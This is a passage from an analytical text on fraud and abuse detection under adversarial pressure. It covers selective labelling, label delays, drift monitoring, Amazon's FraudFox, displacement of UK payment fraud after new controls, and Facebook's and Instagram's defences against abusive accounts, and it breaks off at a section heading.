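In this problem, known as selective labelling, the classifier's own decision determines whether a case gets a trustworthy label. If the shop counts every blocked payment as fraud, each honest customer it turns away becomes another example of fraud, and the next classifier makes the same mistake with more confidence. If the shop leaves blocked payments out, its training data gradually lose the kinds of fraud that it blocks successfully. The next classifier may then let them through again, much as the filter in the 2004 spam game stopped catching earlier tricks.

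A shop or bank can estimate how many of the payments it blocks are fraudulent by approving a small random share of those it would otherwise block, then waiting for disputes. Suppose a bank blocks 1,000 payments a day, worth €100 each on average, and starts letting 1% of them through at random. After a month it has approved 300. If cardholders dispute 210 of these, the bank can estimate that 70% of everything it blocked was fraudulent, give or take about 5 percentage points, and that it has been turning away about 300 honest payments a day. The 210 frauds cost €21,000.

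The approved payments can also go into the training set, where each one gets a weight of 100 because it stands for 100 blocked payments. In general, the weight for a case is

w = P(selected) / P(selected | x, y),

which gives more weight to the kinds of case that are less likely to be selected. (The numerator only sets the overall scale.) For a blocked payment with no random share, the denominator is zero, and no weighting can replace cases that never appear.

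Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this formula on investigators' feedback, and it cut the feedback model's card precision from 32% to about 25%. The riskiest payments are the most likely to be selected, so they get the lowest weights, although they matter most for choosing whom to call. The same formula worked when the researchers selected payments at random from those above €500. This supports random approval, though they did not test it.

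Randomly approving some suspicious payments causes problems beyond the fraud losses. Some cardholders have to dispute payments that the bank already suspected. If the bank makes a new random choice for each attempt, a thief who tries the same payment 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the bank should choose once per card instead. It can save money by approving a smaller share of large payments, but each one it approves then needs a larger weight, which makes the estimates less precise.

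Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reject the alternative of having investigators check some payments at random. They consider it unrealistic because each random check would take the place of a check on a high-risk payment. Random checks would also find little fraud. At the fraud rate in the 2013 data, 100 checks a day would find about one fraud every five days.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose thieves discover a new method that the classifier doesn't flag. They make 10 fraudulent payments on the first day and 10% more each day after that. Once the classifier has 100 labelled examples, it can recognise the method and blocks every further attempt.

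The total number of frauds by the end of day n is 100 × (1.1ⁿ − 1), which passes 100 on day 8. If labels take 3 days, the bank can stop the fraud at the end of day 11, after 185 payments. If they take 30 days, it can't do so until the end of day 38, after 3,640 payments. At €100 each, the losses are about €18,500 and €364,000. Making the delay ten times as long makes the loss almost twenty times as large, because the number of frauds per day keeps growing.

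| Daily growth of the fraud | Frauds with a 3-day delay | Frauds with a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 400 |
| 5% | 159 | 1,141 |
| 10% | 185 | 3,640 |

Fast feedback helps even if it covers only some payments. If investigators checked a tenth of the new frauds and labeled them within a day, the bank would have its 100 examples on day 27, after about 1,200 payments instead of 3,640. But investigators check only what the classifier or a rule flags, and a thief who is evading the classifier will produce few alerts.

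Thieves, meanwhile, know within seconds whether a payment has gone through. If they change methods every three weeks and labels take a month to arrive, the bank learns to recognise each method only after thieves have dropped it. Banks must also validate a new model before deploying it, which adds to the delay.

### Watching the payments while waiting

Until labels arrive, a bank can monitor the payments themselves for unusual changes, but fraud is such a small part of the data that changes in it barely show. Suppose 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, and neither this share nor the behaviour of honest customers changes. Even if every thief switched methods overnight, the share of payments of any kind could change by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the thieves start copying their victims' usual amounts and shops, the payments as a whole will look slightly more normal than before.

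Honest customers can cause much larger changes. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues saw precision drop substantially in December 2013 and suggest that Christmas shopping caused it. A monitor sensitive enough to detect a new fraud would probably raise alarms throughout the holidays.

In Solozobov's 2026 experiment, monitoring without labels caught every change that affected the features and none that affected only the labels. The monitors tracked 52 features, the classifier's scores and its uncertainty over five 30-day periods. To create the label-only drift, Solozobov relabelled more and more of the frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%, and left the features alone. The monitors therefore received exactly the same inputs as in the run without drift, so the result illustrates the limit of monitoring without labels but can't show how often real thieves would escape notice.

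The perfect detection rate for the other changes also overstates how well the monitoring would work at a bank. Solozobov added random noise to three features and counted the drift as detected if the month's monitoring score differed enough from its score without the noise. A bank couldn't make this comparison because it has no undisturbed copy of the month.

Solozobov concludes that banks have to verify some labels at regular intervals, whatever the monitors show. Solozobov also proposes, but did not test, extrapolating from the labels that arrive first. If a fifth of all disputes usually come within three days, a bank can multiply the early count by five to estimate the total. The estimate fails if customers start reporting faster or slower, or if the new fraud is harder for them to spot.

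### Adapting between retrainings

Banks and shops can also design a system to make faster use of the labels it gets. Mao and colleagues keep running statistics on recent fraud, such as the share of payments that proved fraudulent, and give them to the classifier as features. They compute each statistic over a short and a long period. When fraud rises, the short-term figure rises first, and the classifier can respond without retraining because it has learned how such a rise relates to fraud. They report that this model outperformed a static one trained on the same data. Their model still depends on labels, but reviewers' quick verdicts can update the statistics long before chargebacks arrive.

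Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide whether to accept an order or send it to an investigator. Several separate modules each give the order a risk score. FraudFox learns how much weight each module deserves, using an extended Kalman filter, a method for tracking something that changes while noisy measurements of it come in. It works as follows:

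1. FraudFox multiplies each module's score by its weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of fraud, y.
2. When the true class z arrives, 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate order, it calculates the error, z − y.
3. It shifts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. The gain, K, sets the size of the shift and is larger for weights that are still uncertain.
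4. It updates Σ, its record of how uncertain the weights are.

An ordinary filter becomes more certain with every label, so each new label changes the weights less. This is a drawback when fraudsters keep changing their behaviour. FraudFox therefore adds a factor a:

w_new = w_old + aK(z − y)

Σ_new = Σ_old + a(a − 2)KHΣ_old, where H = y(1 − y).

If a is 1, this is the ordinary filter, and the uncertainty shrinks. If a is 2, the uncertainty stays the same. If a is greater than 2, the uncertainty grows, so the next labels have more influence and the effect of old ones fades. Butler and colleagues call this exponential forgetting.

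FraudFox also gives more weight to orders close to the line between acceptance and investigation, because fraudsters who probe the system tend to settle just below it. An order at distance D from the line gets a weight of βe^(−αD). Amazon's engineers choose α and β by trying many values. If α is 1, an order at a distance of 2 counts 14% as much as one on the line. This weighting assumes that fraudsters stop as soon as they get through. The simulated attacker in Sethi and Kantardzic's experiment discarded borderline cases to be safe, so its attacks would get little extra weight.

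The line itself depends on the price. FraudFox accepts an order if its probability of fraud is below

(c + f + vm) / (v(m + d) + f),

where v is the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost to a fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. Suppose that an investigation costs $5, annoying a customer costs $10, the margin is 10% and a fraud loses 90% of the price. FraudFox then accepts a $50 order if its probability of fraud is below 33%, and a $500 order only if it is below 13%. A fraudster can therefore avoid investigation by buying cheaper things, which at least limits the loss on each order.

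As evidence that the system works, Butler and colleagues present a chart of Amazon's fraud losses over time, in which losses after the launch are visibly lower with FraudFox than without it. They do not quantify the saving or explain how they obtained the line for losses without FraudFox. That line is presumably an estimate, since nobody could observe those losses once FraudFox was making the decisions. The chart also omits how many orders were investigated and how many honest customers were delayed, and almost any system that investigated more orders would reduce losses.

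A second test used artificial data with two modules, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which swapped roles partway through. Errors stayed high after the swap when the weights were fixed. FraudFox recovered, and did so faster with forgetting than without. The test shows that the method can shift weight from one module to another. But if fraudsters find a kind of order that none of the modules scores as risky, no set of weights will catch it, and Amazon will have to build a new module.

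## How payment fraud in Britain moved after new controls

When a control stops fraudsters' usual method from working, they may give up or they may move to a different channel, target or method. Such a move is called displacement. British banks have introduced several major controls since the mid-2000s, and their trade body, UK Finance, publishes losses by type of fraud. The table gives losses in millions of pounds from its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

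| Type of fraud | 2016 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Lost and stolen cards | 96.3 | 78.9 | 104.0 | 109.8 |
| Remote purchases with stolen card details | 432.3 | 452.6 | 360.5 | 423.5 |
| Break-ins to online, mobile and telephone banking | 137.0 | 197.3 | 151.7 | 104.4 |
| Scams in which the victim makes the payment | no comparable figure | 420.7 | 459.7 | 576.4 |

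### Copied cards and stolen card numbers

Thieves used to copy the magnetic stripe of a British card onto a blank one. Chip and PIN, which British shops adopted in the mid-2000s, replaced the stripe and signature with a secret number and a chip that is hard to copy. UK Finance credits the chip, and its later adoption abroad, for a decline in counterfeit fraud that began in 2008. Losses from counterfeit fraud fell by 87% between 2016 and 2025.

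Some of this fraud moved abroad. Thieves still attach devices to British cash machines to read the card's stripe, and they film the customer's PIN. They then withdraw money with a copied card in a country without chip and PIN. This is a clear case of displacement, because the thieves use the same method and change only where they withdraw the money.

Thieves can also use a stolen card number online, where no machine reads the chip. By 2016, remote purchase fraud cost almost twelve times as much as counterfeit card fraud. The current figures can't test the usual explanation, that chip and PIN drove thieves online, because they start about ten years after chip and PIN was introduced. Over the years they cover, counterfeit card fraud fell by £32 million and remote purchase fraud fell by £9 million.

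Recent losses don't fit well with the rival explanation that online fraud grew because people shopped more online, rather than because thieves changed their methods. Fraud on online card payments in Britain cost £254 million in 2018 and £251 million in 2025, although people were buying far more online by then. Across all card payments, fraud losses fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. Only the overall decline in that series is believable, because the 2018 ratio is so low that card spending would have had to jump by about 40% that year and fall back the next.

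### Passcodes and smaller thefts

Strong customer authentication requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone. The rules have applied in Britain since September 2019, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*, though the regulator gave online shops until March 2022 to comply. Losses from remote purchase fraud fell by a fifth between 2020 and 2023.

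Losses then rose again, and the number of cases rose much faster, from 2.1 million in 2023 to 3.2 million in 2025. Online shopping can't have grown by half in two years, so it doesn't explain the whole increase. UK Finance's members report that criminals trick customers into revealing their passcodes, then use the passcodes to buy something or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet. The channel hasn't changed, but criminals now have to deceive the cardholder as well as steal the card number. UK Finance doesn't count these cases separately, so their share of the increase is unknown.

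The passcodes seem to have limited the amount stolen in each case. The average loss per remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. The surge in cases may also be ending. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that cases of unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the customer makes the payment, fell by 17% in the first half of 2026.

### When the customer makes the payment

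In an authorised push payment scam, the criminal persuades the customer to send money. The victim may believe the money is going to a solicitor, an investment fund, an online seller or a new partner. These scams cost £576 million in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. They cost another £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than in the first half of 2025.

A model built to detect a stranger using the account has little evidence to use. Suppose 1 transfer in 10,000 comes from a break-in. An unfamiliar device is 100 times as common in break-ins as in honest transfers, an unusual location is 20 times as common, and a new payee is 5 times as common. If the model multiplies these ratios, as a naive Bayes filter would, a transfer with all three signs has about a 50% probability of being a break-in.

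The victim of a scam makes the payment themselves, at home on their usual phone. Only the payee is new, which raises the model's estimated probability that someone has broken into the account to just 1 in 2,000, and the familiar phone and location lower it again. The low estimate is correct, because nobody has broken in. Asking for a passcode doesn't help, because the real customer has it.

Checking for new payees also soon stops helping, because victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments and the criminal is a new payee only for the first. The first payments are usually small, as they often are in investment scams.

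Banks can train models on scams instead of account break-ins, but some scams are labeled very late. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites evidence from 594 cases that victims of investment scams may take an average of 18 months to report them. Banks can also check the receiving account, which may show unusual activity even when the victim's behavior looks normal. A "mule" account, which criminals use to collect and pass on stolen money, may suddenly receive large sums from people who have never paid it before.

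### Checking names and delaying payments

Britain's largest banking groups began introducing Confirmation of Payee in 2020. The customer enters the name of the person or company they are paying, and the bank checks it against the name on the receiving account. If a criminal intercepts a solicitor's email and substitutes another account number, the names probably won't match, and the customer sees a warning.

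The check is much less useful when the victim means to pay the criminal. Someone buying a car that doesn't exist has the seller's account name, so the check finds a match. UK Finance calls these "malicious payee" scams, and the group consists of purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams. It uses "malicious redirection" for scams that divert money meant for somebody else, through false invoices or impersonation of a company's chief executive, the police, a bank or another organisation.

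| Losses in £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payments | 220.3 | 284.2 | 198.1 | 139.3 |
| Dishonest payees | 200.5 | 298.8 | 261.5 | 437.2 |

Between 2021 and 2025, losses from redirected payments fell by £145 million and losses to dishonest payees rose by £138 million. The amounts are similar, but the timing doesn't support near-complete displacement from one kind of fraud to the other. Both kinds of loss fell between 2021 and 2023. From 2023 to 2025, losses to dishonest payees rose by £176 million, while losses from redirected payments fell by only £59 million. Even if that entire £59 million had shifted to dishonest payees, it would explain only a third of the increase. The dates are imprecise, though, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, and many investment scams began a year or more earlier.

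Banks also hold suspicious payments while specialist staff phone the customer. Some call this "breaking the spell". Branch staff can call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering returned to their branch to pay another £15,000. The police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in a van. UK Finance estimates that the scheme prevented £58.8 million in theft that year, equal to a tenth of the amount lost to scams.

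### Making banks refund the victims

Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the one that received it each pay half. A firm can refuse if the customer was too careless, and can deduct up to £100, but it can do neither if a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rules exclude international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

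Many large banks had already refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed the code returned 68% of what their customers lost, compared with 17% at other firms. But receiving banks generally paid nothing, so they had little financial reason to look for mule accounts.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which wrote the rules, reports that firms refunded £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. Nearly a third of the 438,300 claims were out of scope. Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned to evaluate the policy, counted all confirmed scams over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, and found that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

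Frontier also found that scam losses over Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the year after the rules began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Rates of incoming fraud fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms where they had been highest, and by at most 23% at the five where they had been lowest. Some of that difference would have appeared without the rules, because a firm that has an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next.

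The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. It concluded that the rules were at least partly responsible for the fall, but the Payment Systems Regulator attributed the whole £73 million to them in its announcement.

UK Finance reported a 19% rise in losses for 2025, which seems to contradict the 21% fall that Frontier found. Most of the difference comes from how the scams were dated. Frontier counted scams by the date they happened, and only if the victim reported them within six months. UK Finance objects that this limit misses many romance and investment scams, whose victims take longest to realise what has happened. Frontier acknowledges that it can't yet judge the rules' effect on these slower scams, but argues that many of the investment scams recorded in 2025 took place before the rules began.

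Investment scams account for £63 million of the £92 million increase in 2025. Without them, UK Finance's total was about £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025, so it still did not fall. Those totals include international payments, which Frontier left out and which grew by £44 million over the two years. The further rise in the first half of 2026 makes old cases a less likely explanation, but with an average delay of 18 months, scams from late 2024 could still have been entering the figures then.

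Changes in reporting can also create the appearance of a trend. *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, by the consumer group Which?, reported UK Finance's finding that scam cases fell by 20% in 2024. After UK Finance revised its data, the 2026 edition shows almost the same number of cases in 2024 as in 2023.

The refund rules could have changed the figures by making customers careless or more willing to report scams. Frontier found no evidence of either. In January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. This is weak evidence that customers were careful, since firms told Frontier that the carelessness exception was hard to use.

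International payments give the best evidence that the rules displaced some fraud. Scam losses on them stayed between £23 million and £28 million a year from 2020 to 2023, then rose to £50 million in 2024 and £70 million in 2025. Frontier estimates that the increase for personal customers was £39 million, more than half the £73 million fall in domestic scams. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose even more, from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, but that growth had begun before firms knew the final rules.

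The policy's net benefit depends on how much of this was displacement. Frontier estimates that firms' extra costs are £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the policy caused the whole increase in international scams, and slow scams fell as much as the others, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier considers a gain more likely because it expects scams would have grown without the policy.

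### The same shift in Europe

The European Economic Area introduced strong authentication under the same law as Britain. Fraud on bank transfers there rose by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion, and card fraud rose by 4%, to €1.3 billion, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Scams that manipulated the payer made up more than half of the transfer fraud by value. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on transfers, so generous refunds can't explain why these scams grew there.

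The closest British equivalent, scams and banking break-ins combined, rose by only 3% in 2024 and by 8% in 2025. British firms were preparing for the refund rules in 2024, which may have helped limit that year's rise, but a single year is weak evidence. In Ireland, losses from payment fraud rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

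Scams may have grown because strong authentication pushed criminals towards deceiving customers, or because people spend more of their lives online, and the European figures would look much the same either way. They are better evidence on whether authentication works. The card fraud rate was about seventeen times as high for payments to recipients outside the area, where strong authentication may not be required, as for domestic payments. Foreign payments are probably riskier anyway, so authentication probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Overall, fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments from 2022 to 2024, which means much of the increase in euros reflects growth in payments.

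### Generated voices, faces and text

Criminals can now use AI to imitate a relative's voice, create a face for an identity check or write to hundreds of victims at once. There is no official British figure for how much money bank customers have lost this way. Frontier expects that AI has increased scams but could not quantify the effect. The claims about AI in UK Finance's report come in a foreword by two companies that sell fraud detection, and the foreword gives no count of cases involving AI.

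Losses have fallen from the types of fraud that voice cloning should help most. Losses from impersonation of chief executives halved in 2025, to £5.6 million, and those from impersonation of police or bank staff fell by 18%, to £55.5 million. Telephone banking fraud fell by 53%, to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes this partly to software that recognises customers' voices, and partly to fewer people banking by phone. Losses from card accounts opened in someone else's name have halved since 2023, to £16.1 million, even though generated faces and documents should make this fraud easier.

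AI may have made the impersonations more convincing while warnings and name checks made them less profitable, so these declines don't rule out an effect from AI. It could also be contributing to investment and romance scams, which depend on advertisements and long conversations. Which? blames AI for the growth in scams but gives no figure. Payment firms that reported to Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments made through third-party apps, thought fraud was becoming more sophisticated rather than fundamentally different.

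Identity fraud looks worse in another set of records. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half, and that account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. That total doesn't separate cases involving AI from the rest. A bank that tried to count them would have to rely largely on what victims remember, and someone deceived by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned.

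## Facebook's defences against abusive accounts

Social networks learn of abuse much sooner than banks do, because users can report a message as soon as they see it. Facebook's engineers built their defences around speed. Stein and colleagues reported in 2011 that the Facebook Immune System checked every action a user took to read or write something on the site. In March of that year it made 25 billion checks a day, peaking at 650,000 a second. Many checks had to finish before the action could go ahead, and Facebook kept these under 50 milliseconds so the site would not feel slow.

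The engineers traced abuse to three sources: fake accounts that attackers create, real accounts that attackers take over, and "creepers", the engineers' name for real people who bother others, for example by sending friend requests to strangers. Attackers often take over accounts by phishing, which means tricking the owner into typing a password on a false page. Facebook deleted fake accounts, returned stolen accounts to their owners and tried to educate the creepers.

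### The attack and defence cycle

Stein and colleagues describe the contest with attackers as a cycle of four phases.

| Phase | In control | What happens | How Facebook tries to change its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacker | The attack runs unnoticed | Shorten it with user reports and searches for unusual patterns |
| Detect | Attacker | Facebook has noticed the attack but is still preparing a response | Shorten it by building and deploying models faster |
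| Defense | Facebook | The response works, and the attacker has not noticed it | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
| Mutate | Facebook | The attacker looks for a way around the response | Lengthen it by using features that are expensive to change |

In the Mutate phase, the attacker changes the attack to get around Facebook's response. Facebook counts as being in control during this phase because the attack achieves little until the attacker succeeds. A new Attack phase then begins.

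Facebook aimed to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose an attack earns $100 an hour while it works and costs $15 an hour to run, whether it works or not. If the Attack and Detect phases together last 10 hours, and the Defense and Mutate phases together last 30, the attacker earns an average of $25 an hour and makes a profit. If Facebook cuts the 10 hours to 5 and stretches the 30 hours to 60, the average falls to $7.70 and the attacker loses money.

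One early phishing campaign went through the whole cycle. Attackers used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of the owners' friends, and Facebook filtered the messages by their text and volume. The attackers then broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images, as email spammers had done, and spread the messages over more channels. Facebook responded with features based on user reports, these disguises and IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The attackers then needed networks of hijacked computers around the world to get past the IP address checks. Stein and colleagues say this destroyed the campaign, though similar attacks kept coming.

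A second phishing attack began with a small set of stolen accounts, whose messages led people to a fake page. Anyone who typed in a password there lost their account to the attacker, who used it to send more messages. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. Facebook detected it in hour 8, and the volume then fell as Facebook returned the accounts to their owners. If the number of stolen accounts had been doubling every hour, detecting the attack one hour earlier would have halved the losses.

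At first, engineers who wanted to add a feature had to change the classifiers' code, test it and install it on thousands of machines. They shortened the Detect phase by designing a small programming language in which they could define a feature and load it into running classifiers. Some features were more up to date than others. The count of how often a link had appeared in the past hour was at most 15 milliseconds old, while the number of different users who had posted it could be a day old.

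The talk slides *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011) describe a way to limit the damage when a malicious link gets through. Facebook put an extra step between a link and its destination, so it could still warn people when they clicked a link in a message they had already received.

### Speed against accuracy

Stein and colleagues argue that fast detection can matter more than precision or recall. In their example, it is better to detect an attack today with a 2% false positive rate, when it affects 1,000 users, than tomorrow with a 1% rate, when it affects 100,000.

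If the rates apply to the affected users, acting today causes 20 mistakes, while waiting until tomorrow causes 1,000 and exposes another 99,000 people to the attack. Halving the error rate leads to fewer mistakes only if the attack less than doubles in that time, and an attack that grows a hundredfold in a day doubles about every 3.6 hours.

In the example, the number of false positives grows with the attack, which is a reasonable assumption if the response covers only accounts or messages that the attack has touched. But if a classifier checks everything on the site, its false positives depend on the amount of legitimate activity. About a fifth of the 25 billion daily actions were writes, so a 2% false positive rate on writes would mean about 100 million mistakes a day, however small the attack. Waiting a day to halve that rate could be sensible.

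Facebook could limit a classifier's effect with hand-written rules, which its engineers called policies. One sample policy moved a message to the spam folder only if it was a private message, contained a link, and scored above a threshold on both a classifier for fake accounts and one for bad links. The case for acting early with a rough model is much stronger when a policy like this limits the harm the model can do.

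### Features that are expensive to change

Engineers usually choose features by how much they improve a classifier's accuracy. Stein and colleagues also consider what it would cost an attacker to change them. On one slide, Stein calls domains and web addresses cheap and adds "Text is cheaper!" A phisher can reword a message for nothing, but needs access to many computers to vary the IP address.

However, features can become easier for attackers to change. Facebook's earlier phishing classifiers relied heavily on IP addresses and on the distance between successive logins, until attackers began to log in through proxies and hijacked computers. IP addresses don't help against malicious software on the account owner's computer, because the attacker and the owner then share a connection.

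CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop automated programs, lost much of their value because attackers could get people to solve them. A program called Koobface showed Facebook's puzzles to the owner of the infected computer, with a warning that the computer would shut down unless they solved them. Many people complied, and Koobface solved the puzzles about as often as ordinary users did. An attacker without infected computers could pay a company about $1 to have people solve 1,000 puzzles.

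Simple features still work when nobody is trying to evade them. Chain letters on Facebook sometimes grew to 1% to 5% of all communication within minutes, but matching similar texts worked well against them because the people forwarding the letters were not trying to disguise them.

Fake accounts are cheap to replace, so Facebook tried to catch them before attackers earned back what they had cost. Stolen accounts are more valuable because their owners' friends trust them. Stein and colleagues observed that attackers guarded stolen accounts more carefully but used them when fake ones no longer worked.

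### Hiding the response

When Facebook suspected an account of phishing, it could hide the account's messages from everyone but the sender, so the campaign still seemed to the phisher to be working.

Stein and colleagues don't measure how much such concealment helped. DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018), in *Following Their Footsteps*, tested a form of it on Instagram, which Facebook owns. They studied five services that sold likes and followers. Customers gave the services their Instagram passwords, and the services acted through the customers' accounts. Three services followed or liked strangers' accounts, hoping the strangers would do the same in return. The other two made their customers' accounts follow and like one another. The researchers estimated that three of the five together took in more than $1 million a month.

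The researchers set a daily limit on likes and follows for each network from which the services operated. Where ordinary users shared the network, 99% of them stayed below the limit. For six weeks in 2017, Instagram enforced the limit in two ways. For a tenth of accounts, it blocked the extra actions immediately. For another tenth, it let the extra follows succeed and removed them a day later. A third tenth served as a control group and had no limit.

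The services reacted immediately to blocked follows by cutting their activity to just below the limit, and they kept testing the limit. They did not react to delayed removal, even when the researchers extended it to 90% of accounts for about a week. When the researchers switched those accounts to blocking, the services cut back as before.

Instagram could not remove likes after a delay, so it kept blocking them for months. All the services eventually sent their likes through other networks that the blocks did not cover, and one used a large collection of proxies. One service later listed everything it sold as "out of stock", so visible blocking can sometimes drive a seller out of business. Another operation moved its follows back to a network where Instagram was still removing them a day later, which suggests that the operation had never noticed the removals.

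Another possible reason some services didn't react is that delayed removal may have done their customers little harm. Instagram notified strangers as soon as a customer followed them, so they could follow back before the original follow was removed, and the customer then kept the new follower. Many customers wanted the service to unfollow the strangers later anyway. But this doesn't explain the lack of reaction from a service whose customers followed one another, because those customers lost the followers they had asked for.

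Concealment also relies on attackers not checking. A service could have counted its customers' followers a day later and found some missing. Concealment can also harm honest users. If Facebook hides a user's messages by mistake, the user may think friends are ignoring them and won't know there is a decision to appeal.

### An experiment with 102 automated accounts

Stein and colleagues thought that fake accounts had a limited ability to spread abuse, because they lacked trusted connections and a real history. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues at the University of British Columbia soon showed in *The Socialbot Network* that fake accounts could acquire such connections. They ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks in 2011. The accounts had profile pictures of good-looking people and posted random quotations. They first befriended one another so that they would not look friendless.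 Each sent only 25 friend requests a day, because a pilot study suggested that this would avoid CAPTCHAs.

The accounts first sent requests to 5,053 users chosen at random, and 19.3% accepted. They then spent six weeks sending requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends. Of these, 54.6% accepted, and the rate was as high as 80% among people who had many friends in common with the automated account. In all, users accepted 3,055 of the 8,570 requests.

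Facebook blocked 20 of the accounts, all with female profiles, after users had reported them as spam. Boshmaf and colleagues found no evidence that Facebook had recognised that the accounts belonged to one campaign. In the pilot study, Facebook had blocked 14 of 15 accounts that had not posted anything or befriended one another first. A few quotations and some fake friends therefore seem to have been enough to stop most users from reporting an account.

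Once people accepted a request, the automated accounts could see much more of their personal information, and more of their friends' information too. Boshmaf and colleagues report that the number of people whose birth dates the accounts could see rose from 48,810 to 580,649.

The experiment refutes the assumption that fake accounts lack trusted connections. It is a weaker test of the Immune System as a whole, because the automated accounts sent no spam or phishing links, the main targets of Facebook's classifiers, and 102 accounts are very few on a network that then had 750 million users. Facebook might also have responded in ways that outside researchers could not see. But it delivered the friend requests, and most of the accounts kept collecting personal data for eight weeks, whereas Facebook had detected the phishing attack in hour 8.

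### Judging an account by its neighbours

Facebook later deployed Deep Entity Classification, the classifier whose resistance to poisoning comes partly from random sampling. It is meant to catch abusive accounts that have got past other defences. Xu and colleagues based it on the idea that attackers control their own accounts but not the accounts connected to them. For example, an attacker can decide how many friend requests a fake account sends, but not how many its real friends send.

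The classifier summarises the properties of an account's neighbours (its friends, its groups, and other accounts that use the same device or IP address) and of those neighbours' own neighbours. For numerical properties, such as the age of friends' accounts, it calculates the mean, variance, highest and lowest values, and some percentiles. For categories, such as country, it calculates measures like the share of the most common value. Applying these summaries to many properties and many kinds of neighbour produces more than 20,000 features for each account. To save computing, each feature uses at most 50 neighbours, and the system draws a new random sample every time it classifies the account.

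Xu and colleagues left out the account's own properties. One of their experimental spam models had relied so heavily on whether an account posted links that it flagged almost everyone who did. An attacker who discovered this could also have evaded the model by writing the link on a photo.

Suppose a fake account has 30 friends, all fake accounts that the same attacker created ten days ago, so the average age of its friends' accounts is ten days. If real users' accounts are 2,000 days old on average, the attacker must add 30 real friends to raise that figure to about 1,000 days. At the acceptance rates in the British Columbia experiment, this would take about 155 requests to strangers or 55 to friends of friends. Xu and colleagues argue that doing this for many accounts would be too expensive, and that the many rejected requests would alert Facebook's other systems.

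However, the automated accounts of 2011 had an average of 30 real friends each, and Facebook missed most of them. A classifier that considered only the ages of their friends' accounts might have labelled them normal. Other features could have exposed them, because the accounts all ran on one machine, although with different IP addresses, and the people who accepted their friend requests tended to have unusually many friends.

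### Many rough labels and a few good ones

The classifier's 240,000 labels from human reviewers come to only 12 for each of the 20,000 features. A model trained on them alone could easily learn patterns that occurred by chance, which is why the training has two stages:

1. A neural network learns from tens of millions of rough labels, which come from user reports, hand-written rules and the signatures of known attacks. It learns to recognise fake accounts, compromised accounts, spam and scams at the same time, so that what it learns about one kind of abuse can help with the others. Its last hidden layer reduces the 20,000 features to 32 numbers.
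2. A set of small decision trees learns from the human labels, using only those 32 numbers. There are now 7,500 labels for each feature.

The researchers tested the two-stage model on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. At 95% precision, its recall was 50%, compared with 22% for a single-stage version trained only on the rough labels. A conventional model that used about a hundred features of the account's own behaviour could not reach 95% precision at any threshold.

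Half of the 60,000 test accounts were abusive, which makes high precision much easier to reach than on Facebook itself. A model with 50% recall and 95% precision on this test set correctly detects 15,000 abusive accounts and wrongly flags about 790 of the other 30,000, a false positive rate of 2.6%. If only 5.2% of accounts were abusive, the same model at the same threshold would have a precision of about 51%.

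In deployment, reviewers found that at least 97% of the accounts the classifier flagged were abusive. Facebook must therefore have used a stricter threshold, which would have lowered recall. Reviewers also checked 20,000 randomly chosen users a day and found that 3.8% were abusive. Xu and colleagues added the accounts the classifier had removed and estimated that 5.2% would have been abusive without it. The classifier thus caught about 27% of the abusive accounts that other systems had missed, which is consistent with lower recall.

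The 5.2% may be too high. Suppose an attacker always keeps 1,000 fake accounts running and replaces the 100 that the classifier removes. Adding the removed accounts to those still running gives 1,100, although the attacker would have had only 1,000 without the classifier. Other defences might also have caught some of the removed accounts later.

The classifier used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, but removing abusive accounts saved more than that. It also reduced the human review needed to find such accounts by 15% to 20%.

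### Whether attackers adapted

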